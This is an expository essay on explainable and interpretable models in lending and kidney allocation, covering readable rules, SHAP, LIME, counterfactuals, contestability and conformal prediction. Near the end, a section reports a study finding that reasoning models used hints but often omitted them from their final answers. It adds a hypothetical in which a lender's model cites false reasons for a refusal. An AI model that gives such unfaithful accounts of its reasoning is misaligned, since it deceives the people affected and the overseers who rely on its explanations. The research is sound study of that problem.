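Transplant organisations offer each kidney to patients in an order set by national rules. Some kidneys are refused repeatedly until they deteriorate. An organisation can offer a kidney out of sequence to place it faster, but this passes over patients with higher priority. Organisations therefore benefit from knowing early which kidneys will be hard to place. The models in the study estimate the probability p that one of the first 100 patients in the order will accept the kidney.

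Pollack and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and 0.5 to taking an easily placed kidney out of it. If p is the probability that a kidney is easily placed, the expected penalty is 1 − p for keeping it in the order and 0.5p for taking it out. A kidney should therefore stay in the normal order if p is at least 2/3.

They trained the models on about 100,000 kidneys and used another 21,573 to measure how reliable each rule was. The arrangement works like this:

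1. Two readable models assess the kidney. One is a decision tree. The other is a set of 80 rules that an algorithm selected from a random forest, a large collection of trees.
2. Each rule comes with a 99 per cent confidence interval for p. For example, if a kidney scores worse than 90.5 on a standard risk index and has extensive scarring and damaged blood vessels, the tree puts p between 3 and 7 per cent.
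3. A model certifies an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of 2/3. Otherwise it abstains.
4. If both models certify the same action, or one certifies and the other abstains, that action stands.
5. If both abstain or they contradict each other, the case goes to a person. In the study, XGBoost stood in for that person.

The rules settled 93.5 per cent of the 21,574 test cases, each of which was a kidney. The table compares the average cost of the decisions with the average cost of using XGBoost for every case.

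| Outcome of the readable models | Share of kidneys | Cost with XGBoost | Cost with the mixed arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both certify the same action | 79.4% | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| Only the tree certifies | 7.8% | 0.224 | 0.287 |
| Only the forest rules certify | 6.4% | 0.222 | 0.267 |
| No agreed action | 6.5% | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| All kidneys | 100% | 0.131 | 0.143 |

Overall, readability raised the cost by 9.1 per cent and lowered accuracy from 81.5 to 80.2 per cent. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2 per cent of kidneys that only one model certified. If XGBoost decided those as well, the rules would still settle 79.4 per cent of cases and the extra cost would fall to 3.1 per cent. With seven forest rules instead of 80, the arrangement still settled 89.2 per cent of cases at about the same cost.

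A small average loss in performance can still matter to patients. Of 2,738 better-quality kidneys that hospitals had discarded, the mixed arrangement flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 2,079. Nobody knows how many of the additional 159 would have been transplanted.

Accuracy here means agreement with surgeons' and patients' past decisions to accept or refuse kidneys, which may have been mistaken. Because the rules were readable, Pollack and colleagues could have an AI agent compare all 113 certified rules with medical research. The agent recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. Six of those eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury, whose kidneys many hospitals refuse although recent studies suggest that they can work well. The check was exploratory, and doctors have not yet confirmed its results. If the agent is right, a model that predicts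 refusals more accurately is partly just better at reproducing mistaken ones. Reading the rules would then have exposed a problem, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

A bank could do the same, using a scorecard for clear cases and a complex model or a loan officer for the rest. However, disagreement and uncertainty were most common for kidneys of middling quality. The equivalent in lending would be applicants near the cut-off, such as the woman with a 14 per cent risk. An explanation is most useful to these applicants because a small change could get them the loan, and to provide one, the bank would have to send their cases to a loan officer rather than the complex model.

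### Making complex models readable

Images and text are different because a single pixel or word means little alone, so a model has to learn useful combinations of them. INSEAD Knowledge lists face recognition and medical imaging among the uses for which an opaque model may be the only feasible option. Researchers in these areas have tried to make complex models more readable, and the loss in accuracy varies greatly with how much of the model they want people to understand.

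Exposing only the last step of a model's computation can reduce accuracy very little. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a pretrained table model whose prediction is a weighted average of the known outcomes of past cases, with visible weights. On 55 datasets its accuracy was 82.87 per cent, compared with 83.05 per cent for the original model and 83.33 per cent for several runs of the original combined. A loan officer could see which past borrowers counted most towards an estimate, but not how the model calculated their similarity to the applicant, because that calculation still takes place inside a neural network that people cannot interpret.

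Making the inside of a language model readable takes far more computing power. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with most connections forced to zero so that each unit affects only a few others. They could then isolate small circuits that perform simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in computer code. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models with the same ability, and the researchers struggled to keep larger sparse models readable.

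A more modest aim is to leave the model opaque and make its answers easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, the written solutions became harder to follow, and people working under time pressure made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. Rewarding solutions that a smaller model could check kept them clearer but sacrificed some accuracy. Readers can check the mathematics in a clear solution, but it may not show how the model reached its answer.

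### What the scores leave out

Benchmark data are cleaner than a bank's files, since a lender cannot discard applicants with gaps in their records. Billa and colleagues dropped columns with many missing values, then any rows that were still incomplete, and excluded datasets that would have lost too much data in the process.

Test cases also tend to come from the same period as the training cases. Pollack and colleagues assigned donors to training and testing at random, so both groups include kidneys from every year of the study. The share of kidneys accepted within the first 100 places fell from 71.8 per cent in 2016–2019 to 57.8 per cent in 2023–2025. A model in use has to predict outcomes in the following year, and the study does not show whether the rules or XGBoost would predict more accurately after such a change.

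Simple models often benefit from work that experts did beforehand. The kidney risk index condenses several facts about the donor into one number, and a credit file may contain ratios that analysts devised over many years. With raw records, a simple model might do much worse unless someone repeated that work. Complex models can also underperform when little effort goes into them. Koike ran XGBoost with its default settings. On the October leaderboard, tuning XGBoost and combining several versions raised its score from 1,000 points to 1,113.

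Most of these studies do not test whether anyone understands the models they call interpretable. Billa and colleagues rely on proxies such as tree size. The credit study treats logistic regression as the simple option, but for datasets with more than 99 usable inputs, the researchers first combined the inputs into at most 99 mixtures. An applicant would learn little from being told that she scored badly on one of these mixtures.

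In 2022 Andrew Bell and colleagues tested how well people understood models in two public policy settings. They asked people to predict a model's output, identify its most important input, and say how well they thought they understood it. Supposedly interpretable models had no clear advantage over opaque ones. One reason may be that more information about a model can confuse people and make them do worse on such tasks.

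## Tests of explanation methods

A bank that keeps its boosted trees needs a separate method to explain a refusal. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search all run the model on altered versions of the applicant's file and record how the output changes. Their explanations of the same decision can differ a good deal.

### Three explanations of one refusal

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the bank's model uses only income and debts. The refused woman earns £30,000. The bank compares her with a reference applicant who earns £50,000 and owes less. These invented figures are the model's estimates of default risk for each combination:

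| Income | Debts | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 6% |
| Hers | Reference | 8% |
| Reference | Hers | 9% |
| Hers | Hers | 14% |

LIME fits a simple model around one case. It generates perhaps 1,000 variations of her file, runs the bank's model on each, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs to the results, counting the closest variations most. It might find that each extra £1,000 of income lowers the estimated risk by 0.2 percentage points. This estimate holds only for incomes near £30,000. If it held at every income, she would need just over £50,000 to get below the 10 per cent cut-off. But if the risk falls more steeply at higher incomes, the bank's model might approve her at £45,000.

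SHAP divides the gap between her estimate and the reference, here 14 − 6 = 8 points, among the inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. With n inputs, the share of input j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the model's estimate when the inputs in S take her values and the rest take their reference values. The result is the average effect of switching input j from its reference value to hers, over all the orders in which the inputs could switch.

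Income and debts can switch in either order. If income switches first, the risk rises from 6 to 8 per cent, and if it switches second, from 9 to 14. Income's share is the average of these two increases, 3.5 points. For debts the increases are 3 and 6, so their share is 4.5 points. Together the shares equal the full rise of 8 points, from 6 to 14 per cent. SHAP usually averages over many reference applicants. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a version with one approved reference profile, which researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining loan refusals. This version groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise and names the factors with the largest shares.

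A counterfactual search tries altered versions of an applicant's file and reports the closest one it finds that the model approves. To measure closeness, the designer has to decide how to compare a change in income with a change in debts, for example by dividing each change by how much that input varies among applicants. If the search changes only her income, it stops at £45,000. It can also find an approved file by changing only her debts, because her income with the reference debts gives 8 per cent. Finding the smallest change with certainty can take too long for a large model, so most methods look for one that is close to the smallest.

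If the woman earned £50,000, the model would estimate her risk at 9 per cent and she would get the loan. The SHAP figures attribute 3.5 points to income, so she might wrongly conclude that her risk would fall only to 10.5 per cent and the bank would still refuse her. The 3.5 points understate the effect of the higher income because low income raises her risk more when her debts are large, and the Shapley value splits this joint effect equally between income and debt.

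### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, both of which SHAP has:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the model's output for this person minus its average output over a reference group.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate curves, each input's share depends only on its own curve.

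A model whose only input is income shows the problem with completeness. Suppose it predicts a 14 per cent risk for the woman and an average of 6 per cent across all applicants. Income's share must then be 8 points, whatever the shape of the curve. In one such model, the risk falls as soon as income rises above £30,000. In another, it rises until income reaches £35,000 and then falls. Income gets the same attribution in both models, but a small pay rise would lower her predicted risk in the first and raise it in the second.

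In the theorem, the applicant's question is a test with two possible answers, such as "more income lowers the risk" and "more income raises it". Her performance is measured by the probability that she picks each answer when it is true, in the worst case over all possible models. Guessing without looking at the attribution can make these two probabilities add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that relying on a complete and linear attribution cannot guarantee a higher total. The result requires the class of possible models to be moderately rich, as neural networks are, and some reference cases to lie outside the range of changes in question. It does not apply to linear models.

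This is a worst-case result, and it covers many models that no bank would use. A bank that forces estimated risk to fall with income already knows that a higher income would lower an applicant's estimated risk, though it knows this from the constraint and not from SHAP. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average in tests on eight standard datasets. They cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured benefit of a drug. Such values don't justify that conclusion.

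Their alternative is to run the model many times to answer the specific question being asked. For the refused woman, 21 runs, at every £1,000 of income from £30,000 to £50,000, show to within £1,000 where the decision changes.

### Tests that disagree about fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Researchers measure it in many ways, and Shanklin and colleagues show that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

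Suppose another applicant has the same income and debts but has also missed a payment, which brings her estimated risk to 16 per cent. One test removes the stated reason. If replacing her debts with the reference value lowers the estimate by 3 points and erasing the missed payment lowers it by 2, "debts" is the more faithful reason by this test. Another test keeps only the stated reason and sets everything else to the reference values. If the missed payment alone gives 12 per cent and the debts alone give 9, the missed payment is the more faithful reason by this second test.

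Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is wrong, because requiring an accurate explanation doesn't specify whether it should identify a fact the decision depended on or a fact that was enough to produce the decision. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs a reason that passes the removal test.

Some popular measures fail a more basic check. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, deliberately damaged explanations and recorded how often each measure still rated the intact version better. In the harshest test, they shuffled each input's effects, so that a low income might receive the effect of a high one. The infidelity measure rated the intact explanation better only 35 per cent of the time. Two measures that reward explanations for concentrating on a few inputs did so less than 30 per cent of the time, also worse than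 chance, so an explanation's brevity is not evidence that it is accurate. The best measure, which compares attributions with how much the output changes when inputs change, was right 99.8 per cent of the time.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

Selbæk and Hammer propose testing explanations by using them to predict the model's output, which should be possible if they describe the model well. They collected attributions for many cases, averaged them within 20 bands of each input to get one curve per input, and added up the curves to predict new cases. They also included partial dependence, which plots the model's average output as one input varies. The table gives averages over four kinds of opaque model. R² is the share of the variation in the opaque model's output that the predictions reproduce.

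| Predictor | AUC for the real outcome | R² against the opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | 0.917 | – |
| Additive model trained on the data | 0.900 | – |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 | 0.80 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 | 0.70 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.883 | – |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 | 0.54 |

LIME scored low partly because its standard settings shrink the weights. After Selbæk and Hammer rescaled the curves, its R² rose to 0.76, compared with 0.82 for SHAP. SHAP outperformed partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where inputs vary together, but on none of five artificial datasets with independent inputs.

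Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. The opaque model predicts best, and its SHAP explanations convey nearly as much as the additive model does, so an organisation could keep that accuracy with little loss of explanation. They add that a fidelity score does not settle questions of auditing or contesting decisions.

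The same figures can support Rudin's view. The opaque model is more accurate because it captures how inputs combine, and one curve per input cannot show that. An applicant refused because of such a combination would get an explanation that leaves out the decisive part. With an additive model, the curves make up the whole model, so they leave nothing out. The additive model tested here also had no terms for pairs of inputs, which greatly improve accuracy on some tasks. None of the 13 datasets concerned lending. Selbæk and Hammer excluded a well-known German credit dataset because most of its columns had only two values.

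### The same case explained twice

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, notes that LIME draws its variations at random, so a second run can give the same applicant different reasons. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP generally more stable than LIME, and LIME more stable than DiCE, a method that searches for several varied counterfactuals. DiCE sometimes scored close to random explanations. Low stability is a less serious problem for counterfactuals, because several different ones can be true at once.

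An explanation's stability depends on the model as well as the explanation method. On the German credit data, *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) gave LIME explanations a stability score of 0.79 for random forests and 0.64 for LightGBM's boosted trees.

LIME outperformed SHAP in one test of stability. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped numbers such as age into bands and measured how much the attributions changed. On a common scale, the median change was 0.020 for SHAP and 0.007 for LIME. But LIME's more stable attributions came from a simple model that often fitted the original model poorly. Its median R² around a case was 0.545, and for one case in five it was below 0.5.

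Retraining the model can change the explanation too. *Signal or noise?*, a study of neural networks that classify heart recordings, compared attributions from networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. All of the networks performed well, but their attributions had an average correlation of only 0.52. Equally accurate models can work in different ways, so the attribution method may not be at fault. Even then, the highlighted part of a recording may be a result of chance in training, and a doctor could mistake it for a fact about the heart.

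Attributions can mislead even when they describe the model correctly. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals all give importance to inputs that have no statistical link to the outcome. Suppose the incomes on file include a £5,000 allowance for city workers, which is unrelated to loan default. A good model subtracts the allowance, so working in a city lowers an applicant's score. An explanation that mentions the city describes the model correctly, but an applicant would probably take it to mean that city workers are more likely to default.

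All these tests assume an honest operator, and a model's owner can deliberately make explanations mislead.

### Scores against the EU's AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten explanation methods against the Act. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as fidelity, stability and brevity, then weighted each property by how strongly they judged each article to require it. For Article 86, which concerns explanations to people affected by a decision, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which looks for a few conditions that nearly always determine the decision, followed with 0.68. LIME got the lowest possible rating for stability, and the weighted formula gives it 0.40 overall.

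ChatGPT drafted these scores, and Sovrano and colleagues then used their expert judgement to revise every one in light of the research literature. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance. SHAP gets full marks for including every input that matters and no others, which reflects its mathematical properties more than its usefulness to an applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to SHAP because of one of those properties, completeness.

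### When an explanation justifies a reversal

To get a refusal reversed, an applicant has to show that it was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines two ways a refusal can be wrong by the lender's own standards. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Let p(x) be the true probability of repayment for people with the facts x, and τ the minimum probability of repayment that the lender requires, which is 0.9 for the bank.

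- A decision is normatively correct if it matches y, so that the bank lends to her exactly when she would repay.
- A decision is epistemically correct if the bank lends exactly when p(x) > τ.

The bank knows neither y nor p(x). It compares τ with its model's estimate, which is based on the facts in its file. Both the estimate and the facts may be wrong. A decision is contestable in a given sense when it is incorrect in that sense. If 86 per cent of people like the woman repay, her refusal is epistemically correct even if she would have repaid. If the true figure is 93 per cent, she can contest the refusal on epistemic grounds.

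Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find errors by comparing explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from the German credit data. A model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but a counterfactual search found that it would have approved a request for 1,382, even though asking for more should not make anyone a better borrower.

If such similar requests deserve the same answer, one of the two decisions is wrong. The explanation does not show which, and perhaps the lender should refuse both. It shows only that the model makes an error near the applicant, and most models make some errors. This model, a decision tree grown without any limit, was also unusually poor. It was right in about 68 per cent of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been right in about 70 per cent.

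In an artificial example, a single input x, between 0 and 1, equals the true probability of repayment, and the lender requires a probability above 0.5. The model estimates this probability as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is correctly refused. Her counterfactual explanation is that 0.26 would have been enough, which exposes the model's mistake of approving applicants at 0.26. For an applicant at 0.6, LIME would fit the model perfectly and show the estimate falling as x rises, which is the wrong direction. The model's estimates are wrong there, since at 0.55 it gives 0.9, but its decisions are correct because everyone between 0.5 and 0.7 is approved and deserves to be. Anchors have the same limitation.

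Freiesleben and colleagues then describe three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal.

The first is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose the bank trains 100 models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point, and 30 of them would approve the woman. If she deserves approval, 70 models are wrong, and if she doesn't, 30 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. But this figure applies only before the chosen model's decision is known. If refusal is correct, a model that refused her made no mistake. The disagreement shows that the bank's data are not enough to decide her case, which is a good reason for a person to review it but not a sufficient reason to give her the loan.

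Factual errors give an applicant stronger grounds to contest a decision. If the woman proves that she has paid off a debt still listed in her file, and the model approves the corrected file, the bank can reject her challenge only by doubting its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to see their data and run a limited number of what-if queries.

She may also have relevant evidence that the model does not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that decisions should rest on all the available evidence. They offer a proof that, with perfect estimates, using more facts never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions, but this claim holds when the cut-off τ is 0.5 and can fail when it is 0.9. Suppose the cut-off is 0.9 and 92 per cent of a group would repay. The bank approves everyone, and 8 per cent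 of its decisions are wrong. A new fact then splits the group into halves with repayment rates of 89 and 95 per cent. The bank now refuses the first half, and about 47 per cent of its decisions across the whole group are wrong, mostly because it refuses people who would have repaid. It still loses less money if one default costs as much as nine good loans earn, as that cut-off implies. New evidence therefore serves the bank's aims, but it can lead the bank to refuse more people who would have repaid.

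The bank also has no model for weighing a job contract, so an employee would have to judge it.

### Getting a decision reviewed

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard, requiring only enough evidence to trigger a review of a decision, not enough to overturn it. An error in a nearby case might then count as evidence. Even so, they find that counterfactual explanations often fail to meet this standard, for reasons that depend on what went wrong.

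Whether an explanation reveals a data error is a matter of luck. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. If the explanation is that a lower ratio would have been enough, she can see that hers is already lower. If the explanation is about her savings instead, she learns nothing about the error. Showing her the file is a cheaper and more reliable way to reveal it.

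A second problem is that a generally accurate model can be wrong about a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. The man, though, has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. An explanation that names his diet would give him a good argument against the prediction, but only if he knows enough medicine to make it.

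Counterfactuals provide the strongest grounds for contesting a decision when they reveal discrimination. If an applicant would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has evidence of discrimination and does not need to show how well he would have done the job. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical grounds aside. A counterfactual that changes only one characteristic can miss discrimination, because a model might reject someone who differs from the favoured group in both race and sex, and change its decision only if both change. With five protected characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check.

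Huang and Grote conclude that applicants should choose the counterfactuals themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the model and the law. The number of queries would need a limit, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. They do not settle how much of this expense is reasonable. For a small personal loan, an hour of a case worker's time might cost more than the bank earns in interest.

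### Reasons that language models give

A language model can explain its decision in words, without a separate explanation method. Researchers test such explanations by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, an accurate explanation should mention it.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The test used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Training methods and model family predicted the rate better than size. Across all models, the rate was 53.9 per cent for hints that invited the model to agree with someone's opinion and 35.5 per cent for hints that appealed to consistency.

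A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' intermediate text but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. Final answers are usually shorter, which could account for part of the gap.

Suppose a lender used a language model to assess loan files, and one file contained a branch manager's note that the applicant seemed unreliable. The model might refuse the loan because of the note but write a letter giving her debts as the reason. The applicant would see only the letter. The lender could check whether the note affected the decision by removing it and running the file again, several times if the model's answers vary.

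## Confidence measures and what they guarantee

A bank that cannot explain a refusal well can at least report a measure of confidence in its model's prediction. Stapp would consider requiring this for important decisions that rest on complex models. A confidence measure can be a probability, a range or a set of possible answers. Statisticians can prove that some of these measures are right a known share of the time, however complex the model is. But the proofs concern averages over many people, so they don't tell a refused applicant how likely the model is to be right about her.

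### Calibration

The bank's estimate of a 14 per cent risk of default is already a confidence measure, since it implies an 86 per cent chance that she would repay. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that among people with an estimated risk of 14 per cent, 14 per cent default.

To test this, the bank sorts borrowers into bands by estimated risk. Suppose it has lent to 10,000 applicants chosen at random, so that the people it would normally refuse are not missing. These figures are invented:

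| Estimated risk | Borrowers | Average estimate | Share who defaulted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 4,000 | 3% | 4% | 1 |
| 5–10% | 3,000 | 7% | 9% | 2 |
| 10–20% | 2,000 | 14% | 12% | 2 |
| Above 20% | 1,000 | 30% | 24% | 6 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of people in each band:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

Here n_b is the number of borrowers in band b, N is the total, p̄_b is the average estimate and ȳ_b is the share who defaulted. For this bank it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 6, or 2 percentage points.

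The calibration error depends on how the bank draws the bands, a weakness noted in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026). This model's estimates are too low for safe borrowers and too high for risky ones. Over all 10,000 people these errors cancel out, and the model correctly predicts 910 defaults, so with a single band the calibration error would be zero. A bank that gave every applicant a risk of 9.1 per cent would also have perfect calibration, but the figure would not help it decide whom to lend to.

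The Brier score, which needs no bands, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If 14 per cent of a group default, an estimate of 14 per cent for each member scores 0.120 on average, while an estimate of zero scores 0.14 and an estimate of 50 per cent scores 0.25. No single estimate for the whole group scores better than the true rate, so forecasters do best by reporting honest probabilities. The score also falls when estimates better distinguish people who default from those who do not, so a low score does not by itself show good calibration.

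Even perfect calibration does not determine what the woman's own risk estimate should be. Suppose a second model also uses employment contracts, and divides 1,000 people whose estimated risk was 14 per cent under the first model into 500 with a risk of 4 per cent and 500 with a risk of 24 per cent. If both halves default at those rates, both models are perfectly calibrated for these people, but half of them would get a loan under the second.

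### Uncertainty about the world and about the model

A figure of 14 per cent can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. One is about the world. Even if the bank knew the exact default rate among people with a file like hers, it could not tell which of them would default. More records of the same kind would not change this, but new information, such as an employment contract, might.

The other uncertainty is about the model, whose estimate may be wrong because the bank has records of too few similar borrowers. If the 14 per cent estimate comes from 700 defaults among 5,000 similar borrowers, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from 13 to 15 per cent. If it comes from seven defaults among 50 borrowers, the interval runs from about 7 to 26 per cent, and more records would narrow it.

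The distinction matters for her case because the bank's cut-off is 10 per cent. If the interval is 13 to 15 per cent, the refusal is correct by the bank's own standards. If it is 7 to 26 per cent, the bank doesn't know whether she meets its standard, and she has a good argument for a review. Disagreement among equally accurate models is another sign of uncertainty about the model, and the single figure of 14 per cent shows neither that disagreement nor the width of the interval.

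Neither interval would tell her which fact counted against her or reveal a mistake in her file.

### A range that works for any model

Split conformal prediction turns a model's single estimate into a range that contains the truth a chosen share of the time. It is easiest to follow with a numerical outcome. Suppose the bank uses a second model to estimate how much each applicant spends in a month, and 999 randomly chosen applicants have supplied statements that show the true amount. If the bank accepts a 10 per cent chance of error, the procedure, as set out by Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, goes like this:

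1. Train the model on other records and then leave it unchanged.
2. Run it on the 999 calibration cases and record the size of each error, ignoring whether the estimate was too high or too low.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With α = 0.1 and n = 999, this is the 900th smallest. Suppose it is £400.
4. For each new applicant, add £400 to the model's estimate and subtract £400 from it. If the model estimates that the woman spends £1,900 a month, the range is £1,500 to £2,300.

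The calibration cases should play no part in training, because a model usually makes smaller errors on cases it has already seen. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a simple sufficient condition, that the training data are independent of both the calibration cases and the new one.

If the new applicant comes from the same population as the other 999, the range has a 90 per cent chance of containing her true spending. When all 1,000 errors are ranked by size, hers is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 900 smallest. When it is, at most 899 of the other errors are smaller than hers, so hers is no larger than the 900th smallest of the 999. That error is £400, so the range contains her true spending.

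The proof requires the 1,000 cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. It makes no assumption about how the model works, so it covers a scorecard, a thousand boosted trees or a neural network. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states that the guarantee does not depend on whether the model is correct.

The guarantee also holds for a very bad model. If the bank estimated £2,000 for everyone, the 900th smallest error might be £1,100. A range of £900 to £3,100 would still be right for 90 per cent of applicants, but it would be too wide to be very useful. The guarantee covers only how often the range is right, and a narrow range still requires a good model.

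### What 90 per cent leaves open

The 90 per cent is an average over both possible calibration samples and new people, as *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) notes in applying the method to radiotherapy. A single sample may contain unusually small errors, so the true coverage (the share of people whose range contains the truth) can fall below 90 per cent. With a sample of 999, it will usually be between 88 and 92 per cent.

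Differences in coverage between groups are a more serious problem. Suppose the range is right for 95 per cent of salaried applicants, who make up four fifths of the total, and for 70 per cent of the self-employed. Overall coverage is then 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 per cent. Barber and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a doctor who tells patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure could be right for 95 per cent of them overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

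For a yes-or-no outcome, the method returns a set of answers, such as "repay", "default" or both. If it always returned only "repay", it would be right for about 91 per cent of the bank's 10,000 borrowers and meet the 90 per cent target, but it would be wrong about every borrower who defaulted. The bank can avoid this by calibrating separately on people who repaid and people who defaulted.

The woman would like a range that has a 90 per cent chance of being right for people exactly like her. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, restated by Barber and colleagues, proves that no method can guarantee this with a useful range unless it makes assumptions about the population. When inputs such as income vary continuously, the bank has no records of anyone exactly like her, so it cannot rule out that people with her file behave quite differently from everyone with a similar file. To keep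 the guarantee even then, the range would have to be infinitely wide on average.

If the bank assumes that similar people behave similarly, coverage for individuals can approach 90 per cent as the records grow, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the average outcome among people with given characteristics. A default risk is an average of this kind, so the interval of 13 to 15 per cent also depends on the assumption that the 5,000 comparison borrowers are as risky as she is.

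Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee. Suppose the bank wants 90 per cent coverage in every possible group that makes up at least a fifth of applicants. It could aim for 98 per cent coverage overall, because even if all the mistakes fell on one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of its members. Most groups would get much wider ranges than they need, but the paper proves that no method valid for every population can do substantially better. For groups as small as 1 per cent of applicants, the bank would need 99.9 per cent coverage overall. With 999 calibration cases, the cut-off would then be the largest error in the sample.

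### Groups and changing populations

A bank can even out coverage between groups that it names in advance by sorting the calibration cases by group and finding a separate cut-off for each. Suppose this gives £300 for salaried applicants and £700 for the self-employed. Coverage is now 90 per cent in both groups, but the self-employed get wider ranges than before. *Calibrated Counterfactual Conformal Fairness (C^3F)* (2025) treats this as a general trade-off between equal coverage and precision. Small groups are also a problem. If a group has only eight calibration cases, step 3 requires the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the range has no limits.

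*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) shows that the ordinary conformal method is the simplest case of quantile regression, a technique for estimating percentiles. Adding a term for each group lets the cut-off vary between groups, even when people belong to several at once.

Sometimes nobody knows in advance which people a model works badly for. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a second model to estimate how reliable the first is in each case, and forms the groups from those estimates. For example, splitting people separately at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gives six partly overlapping groups. This could protect self-employed applicants even if the bank never thought of them as a group. But if the second model wrongly rates the first as reliable for them, they are grouped with people for whom it works well, and the average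 again hides the first model's errors on them.

All these guarantees weaken when new applicants differ from the calibration cases. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, gives a limit on the damage. With n calibration cases, coverage is at least

1 − α − d − 1/(n + 1)

where d is the total variation distance between the old and new populations. This is the largest difference between the shares of the two populations that fall into any category, however someone defines it. If d is 0.05 and n is 999, a target of 90 per cent guarantees just under 85 per cent. In the paper's own tests, a language model calibrated on school mathematics kept its coverage well above the limit even on a very different set of questions, GPQA-Diamond.

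A five-point loss in overall coverage could still mean a 25-point loss for a fifth of applicants. For coverage within groups, *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) finds an extra error term that depends on how much more common each kind of person has become. Both results also assume that only the mix of people changes, and that people with the same characteristics behave as before. In a recession, borrowers may default more often than last year's borrowers with the same files, and neither result covers that case.

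A bank's records show defaults only among the applicants it approved, a problem called selective labels. A coverage guarantee calibrated on these borrowers assumes that new applicants are exchangeable with them, and refused applicants are not. Unless the bank approves some people at random, the guarantee does not apply to those it refuses.

### Passing doubtful cases to a person

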